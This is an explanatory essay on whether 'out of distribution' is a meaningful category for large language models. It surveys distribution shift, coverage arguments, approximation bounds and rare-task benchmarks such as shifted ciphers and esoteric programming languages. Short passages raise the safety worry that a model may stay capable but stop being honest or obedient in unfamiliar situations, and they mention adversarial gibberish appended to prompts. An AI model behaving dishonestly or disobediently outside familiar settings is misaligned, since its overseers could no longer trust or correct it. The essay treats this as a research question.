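# Is "out of distribution" a real category for learned models?

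## What the claim says, and what a training distribution is

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Some kinds of example are common in its training data and others are rare, and the probabilities of the different kinds make up the training distribution. Researchers call an input "out of distribution" (OOD) when it comes from a source that differs from the training distribution. They commonly expect models to become unreliable on such inputs. For example, a system that learned to read X-rays from one hospital's scanner may make more mistakes on images from another hospital.

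The term is harder to apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn from a large share of everything people have written, and it is unclear what would still count as unlike it. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, expressed a version of the usual worry in a March 2026 podcast, excerpted in the post *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*. He thinks it does not matter whether a language model is intelligent or only pretends to be, as long as the user stays "in the region in which the pretense is actually effective", but that outside that region the model's stupidity becomes obvious. Supporters of what one might call the coverage argument doubt that there is anything outside it. They hold that the training data cover whatever anyone can describe in understandable words, and that the rest is noise.

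In one online discussion of the question, a participant made up an object to show why the term "out of distribution" is puzzling. The participant told a model that a fnurzle is pink, round, made of glass, noisy, 2.5 inches in diameter, corrugated and sparkly, and asked what happens if someone standing in a living room lets go of one. That string of words is very unlikely to appear in any training text, but the model answered that the fnurzle would probably shatter on the floor, possibly with some noise, and that the pieces might scatter or roll.

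The same writer found older kinds of model much easier to judge, and gave two clear cases. The first was a classifier trained only on photographs of dog breeds, which cannot identify a cat. Such a model may not show that an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier for cats and dogs may label an aeroplane wrongly with high confidence, and they argue that a model trained only on its own classes should not be expected to recognise when an input belongs to none of them. The second case was a model that fits a curve to numbers greater than zero and then receives a number below zero. Suppose the true rule is "drop the minus sign, if there is one". This rule and "leave the number alone" give the same result for every positive number, so no amount of positive data can distinguish them. A model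 may therefore learn the second rule and, given −3, return −3 instead of 3.

In both cases an observer can tell where the training data stop, at dogs or at zero, before seeing any of the model's answers. Text has no such clear boundary. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Apart from a few defective entries, every token in the vocabulary appears many times in the training data, so any novelty must lie in the order of the tokens. But almost every long string of tokens is new, so defining "out of distribution" as "a string the model has never seen" would place most ordinary conversations outside the distribution.

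A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a post on the AI-safety forum LessWrong, had asked researchers about the problem for a couple of years without getting a satisfactory answer. The idea of a distribution made perfect sense to the commenter for functions over real numbers, but much less for sequences of tokens, which have no natural order of meaning. One could measure how badly the model predicts a text, but that seemed circular, because it counts a text as unfamiliar whenever it is unfamiliar to the model. The commenter did not regard the problem as hopeless, though, because some inputs still seemed clearly inside the distribution and others clearly outside. The inventor of the fnurzle was in a similar position. The word "transom" repeated 1,700 times and followed by a question mark seemed to be outside, and so did the gibberish that attackers append to prompts to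 confuse a model, but the question remained open for ordinary language.

### Sampling, support and shift

A supervised learning problem, in the account that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives of the theory, begins with a distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y the right answer to it. For a spam filter, x is an email and y is "spam" or "not spam". If P stands for the training distribution, then

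P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x).

The factor P(x) gives the frequency of each input, and P(y | x) gives the probability of each answer given that input. Q is the corresponding distribution of the cases the model is used on.

The standard theory assumes independent sampling from one distribution, or "IID" for short (independently and identically distributed). It works like drawing balls from an urn and putting each one back before the next draw: no draw affects another, and the urn stays the same. Theorists measure a model f by its loss L, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. Its average loss on the n training examples is the empirical risk,

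(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and its expected loss over the whole distribution is the true risk. With enough examples the average comes close to the expectation, so that a model which does well on the training sample will also do well on fresh draws from the same urn. How many examples this takes is the classical question of the field. Both quantities are averages, and a low average is compatible with bad answers on inputs that P rarely produces.

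*Distributional Shifts*, a LessWrong page on the concept, notes that someone who says a model "generalizes well" usually means that it works on new data from a somewhat different distribution. The IID guarantee does not cover such data.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives more than zero probability. For the curve above, the support is the positive numbers, so −3 lies outside it. For text, the support depends on whether "the distribution" means the training file or the process that produced it. The file is a finite sample in which the fnurzle prompt has a frequency of zero, as does nearly every sentence that anyone will write next week. The process, people writing about whatever occurs to them, gives the prompt a tiny probability above zero. Anyone who says the training distribution covers the fnurzle must therefore mean the process, which we can only estimate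 from the sample, and the model is one such estimate.

P and Q can differ in more than one way. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of the field, build their account on two of them:

- **Covariate shift.** The inputs change while the right answer to each input stays the same: P(x) ≠ Q(x), but P(y | x) = Q(y | x). The training photographs show dogs on grass, and then a dog turns up in a raincoat against a dark background. It is still a dog.
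- **Concept shift.** The right answer to the same input changes: P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x). The question "Who is the prime minister?" has a new answer after an election, though every word of it is the same.

The survey also counts new categories as concept shift, such as when a classifier for cats and dogs is shown a fox. The classifier has no output for "fox", which is a slightly different problem from a change in what an animal is called. A language model can write any word, so it largely avoids the difficulty that made the dog-breed classifier such a clear case.

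Coverage cannot prevent errors caused by concept shift in the strict sense. The question about the prime minister may occur thousands of times in the training text, well inside the support on any definition, and the model may still answer wrongly because the text is old. More data of the same age would make it more confident in the mistake. The dispute over coverage is mostly about covariate shift.

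Such shifts have ordinary causes. Tamang and colleagues mention a handwriting data set whose collectors removed illegible characters, although real writers still produce them. They also mention models that predict electricity demand from past usage, temperature and humidity, and that fail as the climate changes and renewable sources come into use.

### A language model has several training distributions

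The definitions above assume one urn, but a modern language model is trained on draws from at least three in turn. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the kind of response they want. After that, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts.

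Later stages of training get their data differently, as in Anthropic's method Constitutional AI. A comment under *Broadening the training set for alignment* describes two steps. Developers first put a written principle in the model's prompt and fine-tune the model on what it then produces. Next, in reinforcement learning, a judgement based on the same principles decides between two responses. The developers choose the prompts, and much of the remaining data is the model's own output. The resulting distribution depends little on the frequencies of human writing, and it changes as the model changes.

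The stages can also favour different answers to the same question. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. A model completing a sentence about one may reproduce the habits of its training text. The paper cites work by Gupta and colleagues, who found that models leaned towards heads even when the prompt stated that the coin was fair, because people write "heads" more often. That lean is correct as an estimate of human writing, but someone who wants to know the chances of a fair coin needs 50 per cent. Recent models undergo reward-based tuning on top of language modelling, and the paper argues that as people use models differently, they should also change what they expect the models' probabilities to be.

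"Covered by the training data" is therefore incomplete unless we specify which data. Pretraining data may cover a request to run a company for a month without supervision very well, since it includes memoirs, textbooks and court records about running companies. The fine-tuning examples and reinforcement-learning tasks may contain nothing like it. Such a model could know a great deal about what managers do but have no practice doing it. Whether the developers had shaped its conduct in that role is a separate question.

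### "Any difference" is too wide a definition

Many papers define data as out of distribution (OOD) if their distribution differs from that of the training data. *Explanation Shift* (2023) applies this definition to inputs, and Tamang and colleagues apply much the same one to inputs and answers together. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise this standard definition, which they call "difference-in-distribution". They argue that the field uses "OOD" ambiguously, so people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

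The definition excludes very little. Tuesday's emails do not have exactly the same distribution as Monday's, so a spam filter trained on Monday's emails is out of distribution on Tuesday, though it will usually still work well. Tamang and colleagues write that a model trained in the ordinary way "will perform poorly" once the distributions differ. That does not follow from the definition alone, which covers even the smallest difference. *Explanation Shift* separately defines a change in the distribution of the model's predictions. Inputs can shift without changing that distribution.

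The definition is also awkward because it applies to sources or collections of inputs, whereas people usually want to know about one prompt. This matters more for chatbots than for spam filters. A single sentence does not have a distribution, and the same sentence could come from the training source or from a different one. Calling it "out of distribution" requires a further rule, such as that its probability under P must be below some threshold, and somebody has to choose that threshold.

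In place of the single definition Farquhar and Gal distinguish four meaningful types of OOD data: transformed-distributions, related-distributions, complement-distributions and synthetic-distributions. Some rough illustrations, for a model that learned from photographs of dogs:

| Type | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Transformed | The same sort of dog photographs, with blur or a change of colour |
| Related | Dog photographs from another country, with other breeds and backgrounds |
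| Complement | Photographs of everything that is not a dog |
| Synthetic | Images that somebody constructed for a test, such as a dog with a cat's fur |

Farquhar and Gal also sort existing data sets, tests and techniques by these types, and they offer a template for researchers to state the range of shifts they have considered. Anyone making the coverage argument should likewise state which types of shift they mean. A language model's success with spelling mistakes and regional slang is good evidence of how it handles transformed and related text, but it doesn't show how the model will do on a kind of task absent from its training data.

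### The coverage argument in six premises

What follows is a reconstruction. The pieces come from scattered statements, many of them in forum threads where people were answering one another, and a person who accepts some of them need not accept the rest. Put together as strongly as the material allows, they run as follows:

1. Whatever someone can describe in understandable words has a probability above zero in the training distribution.
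2. A model has learned whatever has a probability above zero in its training distribution.
3. A model handles new combinations of learned parts as well as it handles the parts.
4. Whatever nobody can describe is noise.
5. Nobody can draw a line between inside and outside the distribution, and the label "out of distribution" does not help anyone predict failure.
6. Good conduct carries over to new situations along with ability.

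The premise about describable situations is the most plausible of the six if "the training distribution" means the process of human writing. It also establishes the least by itself, because it is about the data and not the model. Concluding that the model is competent in those situations requires the further claim that a model learns anything with nonzero probability. IID theory doesn't guarantee this, because it bounds only the average error.

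To handle the fnurzle, a model has to recombine familiar parts, because the full description probably never occurred in training. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) defines this kind of novelty exactly for image generators. It represents an image as an ordered list of concepts, such as a colour followed by a shape. A list is out of distribution if no training image has that combination, and it is compositionally out of distribution if, in addition, each of its concepts occurs in the same position in some training image. For example, a red ball is compositionally out of distribution for a model that has seen red cubes and blue balls but never a red ball. The paper distinguishes a further case, in which the same concepts have occurred together in another order, but at least one has never occurred in its current position. An example is an image with a dog on the left and a cat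 on the right, when every training image has the cat on the left and the dog on the right.

By this standard the fnurzle prompt is compositionally out of distribution, because pink things, round things and glass things are all familiar. It is also an easy case, because only one of the seven properties, that the object is made of glass, matters much to what happens when it hits the floor. A model that ignored the other six would give nearly the same answer. The example shows that an unseen string need not cause difficulty, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks in which every part matters and the parts affect one another.

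The claim about noise covers the remaining cases, the 1,700 transoms and the attackers' gibberish. A supporter can concede that models behave strangely on such strings and add that nobody has a sensible answer in mind for them. This defense works only if nobody has a sensible answer in mind for any input that can't readily be described, and if the model's reaction to those inputs has no important consequences.

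The premise about drawing a line contains two claims. The geometric claim, made by supporters of the coverage argument, is that none of the boundaries researchers have proposed works, including the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that encloses all the training points. The claim about use, made by critics of the label, is that people apply it only after a failure, in which case it explains nothing. Some support for this second claim comes from engineers who build monitors for deployed systems. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guerin and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should be judged by how well it discards wrong predictions, which is a different task from spotting unusual inputs. In their experiments on popular data sets, good results at out-of-distribution detection could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors on that task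 did not identify the one that was best at catching errors. These results show that the two tasks differ in practice, but not that they are unrelated, as they would have to be if the label "predicts nothing."

Probably not everyone who has defended the other premises had the one about conduct in mind. It belongs here because it answers a worry that leads many safety researchers to care about the subject. According to *Distributional Shifts*, people in the field expect neural networks to do well on average while the situation of use statistically resembles the training data, but as the situation moves further away, they worry about catastrophic behaviours that were very rare on the original inputs. Someone could accept that a model will stay capable in every describable situation and still doubt that it will stay honest or obedient in all of them.

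The premises in this list are in some tension. The claims that every describable situation is covered and that the rest is noise both require a line between inside and outside, but the premise about drawing lines denies that there is one. A supporter can say that everything of interest is inside the distribution, or that "inside" and "outside" mean nothing for a language model, but it is hard to say both. In online arguments, people sometimes switch between the two, answering an example of failure with "that was just noise" and an example of success on something new with "there was never a boundary".

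### The strong version and the weak version

The strong version of the coverage argument is that OOD does not exist for models that have learned from most of human writing. The weak version is that OOD is a matter of degree. The two can sound alike in conversation, but they have quite different implications.

*Broadening the training set for alignment* states the weak version well. It argues that the usual division into IID and OOD is too coarse, because what matters is how far an input is from the training data and in what ways. The view came out of its author's work, from about 2000 to 2022, in a laboratory that built neural networks as models of brain function. The post pictures the training data as an island, using the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. Held-out photographs of familiar forks, at other angles and in other light, are on the island. A new fork of similar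 design is near the shore. If the network has seen forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is in a lake, with training data on most sides but none at that exact spot. Forks with two or six tines are in a bay, because they are familiar in material, shape and lighting but beyond the data in number of tines, the one dimension that matters. A wooden fork with two tines, backlit and seen from below through a transparent table, is well out to sea. The post puts training a model as a chatbot and hoping that the result extends to running the world in about the same place.

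There is no agreed way to measure how far a text is from the training distribution. People disagree, for example, about whether someone who has spent years playing board games with dice and pieces is learning in or out of distribution when they take up an unfamiliar one. The phrase "outside the training distribution" can mean just beyond the data, or it can cover every kind of thinking that models cannot yet do. Without a measure of similarity, we cannot meaningfully ask how a model would perform on a task 99, 80 or 50 per cent similar to its training tasks.

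This vagueness does not establish the strong version, just as the lack of a sharp line between a few grains of sand and a heap does not show that there are no heaps. The strong version requires the premises on description, learning, recombination and noise all to hold, and also the premise on conduct if it is to offer reassurance about behaviour as well as ability. It has the testable consequence that if a task has a clear description, the rarity of such tasks in the training data should make no systematic difference to how well the model does. On the weak version, performance may fall as tasks become rarer or stranger, and experiments are needed to find out how steeply and along which dimensions.

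## Whether non-zero probability amounts to coverage

The claim that everything describable has some probability is literally true of a language model's outputs. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. A power of e is never zero, so apart from rounding, every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so every string has some chance too, including the fnurzle question and the 1,700 transoms.

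An untrained network also gives every sequence a non-zero probability. If it has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and spreads its probability evenly over them, it will write a given correct answer of 20 tokens about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Zhao notes that the probabilities in neural language models are usually above zero, but that the probabilities of whole sequences can be astronomically small. A supporter of the coverage argument can't mean non-zero output probability by "covered", because a model that has learned nothing would qualify.

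### The model's support and the data's support

The relevant support is that of the data. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The prompt "abaa" already has an a after a b, so its probability in the training distribution is zero. The trained model still assigns probabilities to continuations of this prompt, but the training loss does not depend on them because the prompt never occurs in training.

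The model completed such prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7 per cent of the time on average over 20 training runs, against zero before training. The researchers also trained two more models with an extra set of helpful or poisoned examples. Both reached the same minimal test loss, but their success rates on the impossible prompts were very different. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7 per cent to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and a training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. So a model can do something sensible outside the support of its data, but the data do not determine whether it will.

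Zhao states the general difficulty as an impossibility result. Suppose some inputs never occur in training but do occur in use, and nothing else constrains the right answers to them. Then two problems can have identical training data but opposite answers on those inputs, and no learner can guarantee a low error on both. The curve for positive numbers was an example. The premise about describable situations matters here because, if human writing gives all of them a probability above zero, the impossibility result applies to none of them. That still leaves open how much a very small probability helps.

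### What a rare situation can cost

Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution in use, as before. Let L(x) be the model's expected loss on input x, which is never negative, and suppose that the right answers are the same in training and in use. The expected loss in use is then

Σ Q(x) · L(x) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x) / P(x)] · L(x) ≤ C · Σ P(x) · L(x),

where C is the largest value of Q(x) / P(x). That fraction is the density ratio, which measures how many times more common an input is in use than it was in training. The model's error in use is therefore at most C times its error on the training distribution. If some input occurs in use and has zero probability in training, C is infinite and the bound is empty. Probabilities above zero remove that particular problem, but they do nothing to keep C small.

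Suppose that one training example in a million involves chains and links, the units of old land surveys. A firm of surveyors adopts the model, and such questions make up 1 per cent of its use. The density ratio is 0.01 / 0.000001 = 10,000. A model that always fails on these questions, and never on anything else, loses 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy on the training distribution, too little to notice. In the firm's use it loses 1 percentage point, which is 10,000 times as much, so the bound holds with equality.

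The model may also never have met the situation. Among 100,000 independent training examples, the chance that none involves chains and links is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.905,

or about 90 per cent. Language models train on far more than that. In a billion documents, a situation of this frequency would turn up about 1,000 times, so the objection only starts to bite for rarer ones. At one in ten billion, the chance of finding no example among a billion documents is again about 90 per cent.

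A supporter could reply that the model will have learned enough from related questions, here other unit conversions, and that may well be right for chains and links. But this reply relies on the premise about new combinations, and the situation's tiny probability does nothing to support it. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a model may still answer every rare question correctly. Only experiments can show how much rarity reduces real models' accuracy.

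### Coverage with a threshold

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage using the ratio between a response's probability in the data distribution and its probability under the trained model. For a chosen number N, it measures how often a response drawn from the data distribution is at least N times less likely under the model. The lower this share, the better the model's coverage. N is also the number of attempts in a method that samples N responses from the model and keeps the best according to some score. The paper proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for this method to succeed. A correct answer with a probability of one in a million would take about a million attempts, plus a reliable way of recognising it.

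Average loss can hide poor coverage. In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, the model's average divergence from the data distribution fell steadily during training, while its coverage could get worse. The paper also gives the example of a coin that lands on 1 with a small probability p. If the data contain no more than 1/p tosses, there is a substantial chance that they all came up 0 (about 37 per cent at exactly 1/p tosses). If they did, the best-fitting model assigns zero probability to 1.

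Chen and colleagues see little hope of good coverage for a task unless the data distribution itself covers the task reasonably well. They assume that good responses have a probability above some fixed minimum, which is a much stronger assumption than non-zero probability. Their example uses a 10 per cent chance of a correct response.

### Rare tasks and heavy tails

The density-ratio bound applies to whole tasks as well as to single inputs. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) uses it to study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. The paper treats the training data as a mixture in which each task θ is drawn from a distribution π and then generates a sequence of examples. When the test tasks cluster tightly around one task θ*, the density ratio is proportional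 to 1/π(θ*), so halving the frequency of a task in training doubles the bound on its error.

Another theorem in the paper gives a much smaller penalty for rare tasks. It assumes an ideal Bayesian predictor that takes the training frequencies of the tasks as its prior and updates correctly on each example. After T examples, its error in identifying the task is at most a constant times log(1/π(θ*)) / T, where π(θ*) is the task's training frequency, plus a remainder that shrinks as T grows. For a task with a frequency of one in a million, the logarithm is about 14, whereas the factor in the density-ratio bound is about a million. If the task had zero probability in training, the error does not vanish as examples accumulate.

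Azizian and Hasan find that including many unusual tasks in training involves a trade-off. In a heavy-tailed distribution, probability falls off slowly as tasks become more unusual, so π(θ*) is higher for remote tasks and a model can identify them from fewer examples. But the model also needs more training tasks before its results on the training sample carry over to new tasks from the same distribution.

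Azizian and Hasan's experiments agree with this. They trained transformers to do linear regression from 64 examples in the prompt. The training tasks came from distributions with equal variance but different tails, and the test tasks lay at increasing distances from the centre. With unlimited training tasks, the light-tailed distribution gave better results for small shifts and the heavy-tailed ones for large shifts. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed distributions lost their advantage. All the experiments used numerical tasks, and Azizian and Hasan leave tests on large collections of text to future work.

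### The universal mixture

The strongest formal version of the coverage argument builds on the logarithmic price. It goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s proposed a way of predicting any sequence that a computer could generate. Feed a universal computer a program made of coin flips, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x. Let μ be an environment, which here means a computable process that produces sequences, possibly with some randomness, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. With probability 2^(−K(μ)) the coin flips happen to spell out that program, and the computer then prints x with probability μ(x). Hence

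M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

According to *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, this inequality is the central ingredient in the proof that M's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

The left side is the total loss, in bits, of someone who predicts x with M. The first term on the right is the loss of someone who knows μ exactly. If a 1,000-bit program describes the environment, the person using M therefore loses at most about 1,000 bits more than the person who knows μ, however long the sequence is. Over a million symbols, that averages at most about 0.001 extra bits per symbol. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives Solomonoff's related result that the expected sum of squared errors stays below K(μ) · ln 2 plus a constant.

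M seems to offer everything a supporter could want, since it gives every string some probability and covers every environment that a program can describe, and its extra loss in each is limited to the length of the description. The same reasoning works for more ordinary mixtures. If an environment has weight w in the training data, the ideal predictor for those data loses at most log₂(1/w) extra bits in it, or about 20 bits when w is one in a million.

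However, nobody can run M. The function K is not computable, and *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors* shows that no computable predictor satisfies an inequality of this kind for every computable environment. "Describable" also has a special meaning in the theory. "Run this company for a month" is a short instruction because the reader supplies almost everything it refers to. A program for that environment would have to contain the customers, the suppliers and the tax office.

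M also keeps learning for as long as the sequence lasts. A deployed language model usually has fixed parameters and can adapt only to what is in its context, so it may not see enough of an unfamiliar environment to recover from its early mistakes.

The total also doesn't determine when the errors occur. In a deterministic environment with a 1,000-bit program, M may give the correct next symbol a probability below one half about 1,000 times, since each such mistake adds at least one bit to the total, and these mistakes need not come at the start. For example, a process might print 0 until some arbitrary step near the millionth and 1 from then on. Its program is short, because specifying the step takes only 20 bits or slightly more. But by that step M gives another 0 a probability close to one, so its prediction at the switch is badly wrong, and its excellent average is little help to someone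 who relied on it for a warning.

### Predictors that are only nearly ideal

A trained network can at best approximate an ideal predictor, and small approximation errors can undo the logarithmic guarantee. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected total loss on the training mixture is within η bits of the ideal. In an environment of weight w, its summed squared error can exceed the ideal predictor's by an amount of order η/w. For the universal mixture this is η · 2^(K(μ)), and they prove that the worst-case excess is this large for infinitely many environments.

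To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose a binary sequence has an opening with a probability of one in a million under the mixture, but that opening always occurs in the environment μ. After that opening, we replace the ideal predictor's next 10,000 predictions with 50/50 predictions and change nothing else. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, but under the mixture only one sequence in a million reaches it, so the expected loss rises by at most 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 bits. In μ, every sequence reaches all 10,000 replacements. If μ is deterministic, each adds ½ to the squared error, for a total of 5,000. The ideal predictor's total squared error, in an environment with a weight of one in a million, is at most about 14.

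For an environment with a 1,000-bit program, η would have to be below roughly 10⁻²⁹⁸ bits for the bound to fall to the order of 1,000, and no training run will achieve that. Reizinger and colleagues prove something similar about in-context learning. Given a distribution that supports it, there is another distribution, within any divergence however small, that gives the wrong answer once the prompt is long enough. This is possible because long prompts of the right form are so improbable.

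On average the results are much better. Li and Teng show that the excess error is only of order η if environments come up as often in use as in training. If no environment is more than C times as common in use as in training, the error bound is of order log C + C · η. With the surveyors' ratio of 10,000 and an η of 0.01, log C is about 13 and C · η is 100, so the approximation error already dominates. Li and Teng think this contrast helps explain why models can have strong benchmark averages and still do poorly in rare environments. They also take it as a reason to add targeted or synthetic data for important, underrepresented tasks.

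All of this concerns worst cases. The proof places errors where they add least to the training loss and do the most damage in use, but actual training need not do so. A network might learn one procedure that works for both common and rare tasks, or a simple shortcut that works only for the common ones. Either outcome is compatible with low average loss and with rare tasks having non-zero probability, so theory does not establish that a model has learned everything that has some probability in its training distribution.

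### When the right answer changes

The density-ratio bound assumes that the right answers stay the same. A bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 does not. It applies to problems with two possible answers. Let H be a class of classifiers, and let ε_P(h) and ε_Q(h) be the error rates of a classifier h in training and in use. In a slightly condensed form of Zhao's notation,

ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + D + λ.

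D measures how far apart the two sets of inputs are for this class. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees under P and how often it disagrees under Q. λ is the lowest sum of errors, ε_P plus ε_Q, that a single classifier in H can achieve.

The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves this lowest sum. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in use at most D more often than in training, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if one labelling rule is correct in both settings and belongs to H.

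λ is positive when a fact changes after training ends. Suppose a model's training text stops in 2019, and 2 per cent of its inputs are questions whose answers have since changed, such as "Is the United Kingdom a member of the European Union?" Suppose also that the inputs have exactly the same distribution in training and in use. Then every density ratio is 1 and D is zero, so coverage of the inputs is as complete as it can be. But any classifier must get each of those questions wrong under either the old answer or the new one, so λ is at least 0.02. A model that made no errors in training will be wrong 2 per cent of the time in use.

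The bound is less helpful for predicting such failures in advance. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) points out that λ depends on the right answers in use, which are unknown in practice. Even a λ of zero may not help. The paper uses a version of the bound that replaces D with the difference between how often h and h* disagree in training and how often they disagree in use. If h* is always right, so that λ is zero, this is the difference between h's two error rates. The bound then reduces to the statement that the error in use is at most the training error plus the difference between them, which is true of any two numbers.

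Counting pairs of questions and answers doesn't establish coverage, because the pair made up of the membership question and the answer "no" had almost no probability in text from before 2020, so its density ratio is enormous. Adding the date to the question doesn't help either. The right answer to "Is the United Kingdom a member of the European Union in 2026?" never changes, but text that ends in 2019 contains at best guesses about it. A more practical remedy is to put a recent news report in the prompt, because the model then only has to find the answer in the report, a task its training data cover very well.

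## Tasks that can be described exactly but are rare in training data

A fair test of the premise about learning needs a task that is described completely, because otherwise a wrong answer may only mean that the question was vague. It also needs an equally difficult task that is more common in training data. If the strong version of the coverage argument is right, a model with full instructions should do about equally well on both.

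### Common and rare versions of the same task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of comparison on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reasoned that models that learn to predict the next word of internet text should be more accurate when the task is common in that text, when the right answer is a probable piece of text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable. They expected this even for tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer.

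The clearest example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Decoding a shift of 2 takes the same skill as decoding a shift of 1 or 3, but people use some shifts far more than others. Writers explain the idea with a shift of 1, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. The prompts stated the shift and included an encoded example. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of the messages with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. It stayed below 3 per cent on every shift except 1, 3 and 13. Its wrong answers could be quite fluent. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

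Other pairs of tasks gave similar results for GPT-4:

| Task | Common version | Correct | Rare version | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 13 | 51% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin, with the ending "-ay" | 39% | The same rules with the ending "-uv" | 13% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Compute a function | (9/5)x + 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
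| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82 per cent of the time in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order, so sorting backwards was not much harder in itself. McCoy and colleagues estimated that these two orders are about equally common in web text, whereas alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as its reverse. Frequency doesn't explain everything, though, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which was by far the most common in the researchers' sample of web text.

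They explain the effect of the answer's probability with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output).

A coded message has only one correct decoding, so the probability of the output, P(output), should make no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly assigns some probability to several decodings. Suppose the coded letters favour the correct word over a wrong one by 10 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times more common in that position. The model then rates the wrong word 10 times as likely as the correct one. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of ordinary news sentences correctly, but only 13 per cent of sentences in which the researchers had substituted unlikely words and shuffled the order. The probability of the input had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with the same cipher, it got 21 per cent of the probable ones right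 and 11 per cent of the improbable ones.

McCoy and colleagues also describe work from the same year by Wu and colleagues, who changed a familiar convention and told the model about the change. In one task, the model had to execute Python code as if list items were numbered from 1 instead of 0. Models reliably did worse under the altered convention.

These results don't show that the models were unable to do the rare tasks. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare tasks are harder than common ones, and they used simple prompts although they knew that asking a model to work step by step can make it much more accurate. The figures are also for models from 2023. They are still a problem for the strong version of the coverage argument, because "shift each letter back two places" is as complete an instruction as "shift each letter back thirteen places", but GPT-4 could follow only the second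 with any success.

### Programming languages that few people use

In a more recent test, *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems and asked models to solve each one in five programming languages that were designed to be strange. The problems range from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. In principle, any algorithm that works in Python can be written in all five languages. To measure rarity, the researchers counted the projects tagged with each language's name on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Python had 684,596, about 340 times as many as the most common of the five languages and over 60,000 times as many as the rarest.

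The prompt contained the language's documentation and the problem description. A program counted as correct only if it produced exactly the right output on six tests. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. For the rare languages, the table gives the best score among the five models tested, first with the documentation alone and then with whichever of the researchers' five prompting methods worked best.

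| Language | What a program looks like | Tagged projects | Documentation only | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight commands that act on a tape of memory cells | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Symbols on a grid, read in changing directions | 86 | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions | 25 | 0% | 1.2% |
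| Shakespeare | The dialogue of a stage play | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Every solved problem came from the easiest quarter of the set. According to the EsoLang-Bench project page, training data for its languages is 5,000 to 100,000 times scarcer than for Python. That range differs from the one above, and nobody outside the companies can count what their models were trained on, so such ratios are only rough.

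Adding three solved examples to the prompt hardly helped, and the gain was not statistically significant. Sharma and Chopra put the average gain at 0.8 percentage points, but averaging their published scores over all models and languages gives only about 0.3. Such low scores make small effects hard to detect, but they rule out the large improvement one would expect if the models only needed a demonstration. Sampling eight programs per problem, and counting the problem as solved if any of them worked, didn't help much either. The most effective method was to run the model's program, show it the errors and let it try again, up to five times. With this method GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model run at a very high reasoning setting, solved 9 of the 20 easiest Befunge-98 problems but none of the other 60.

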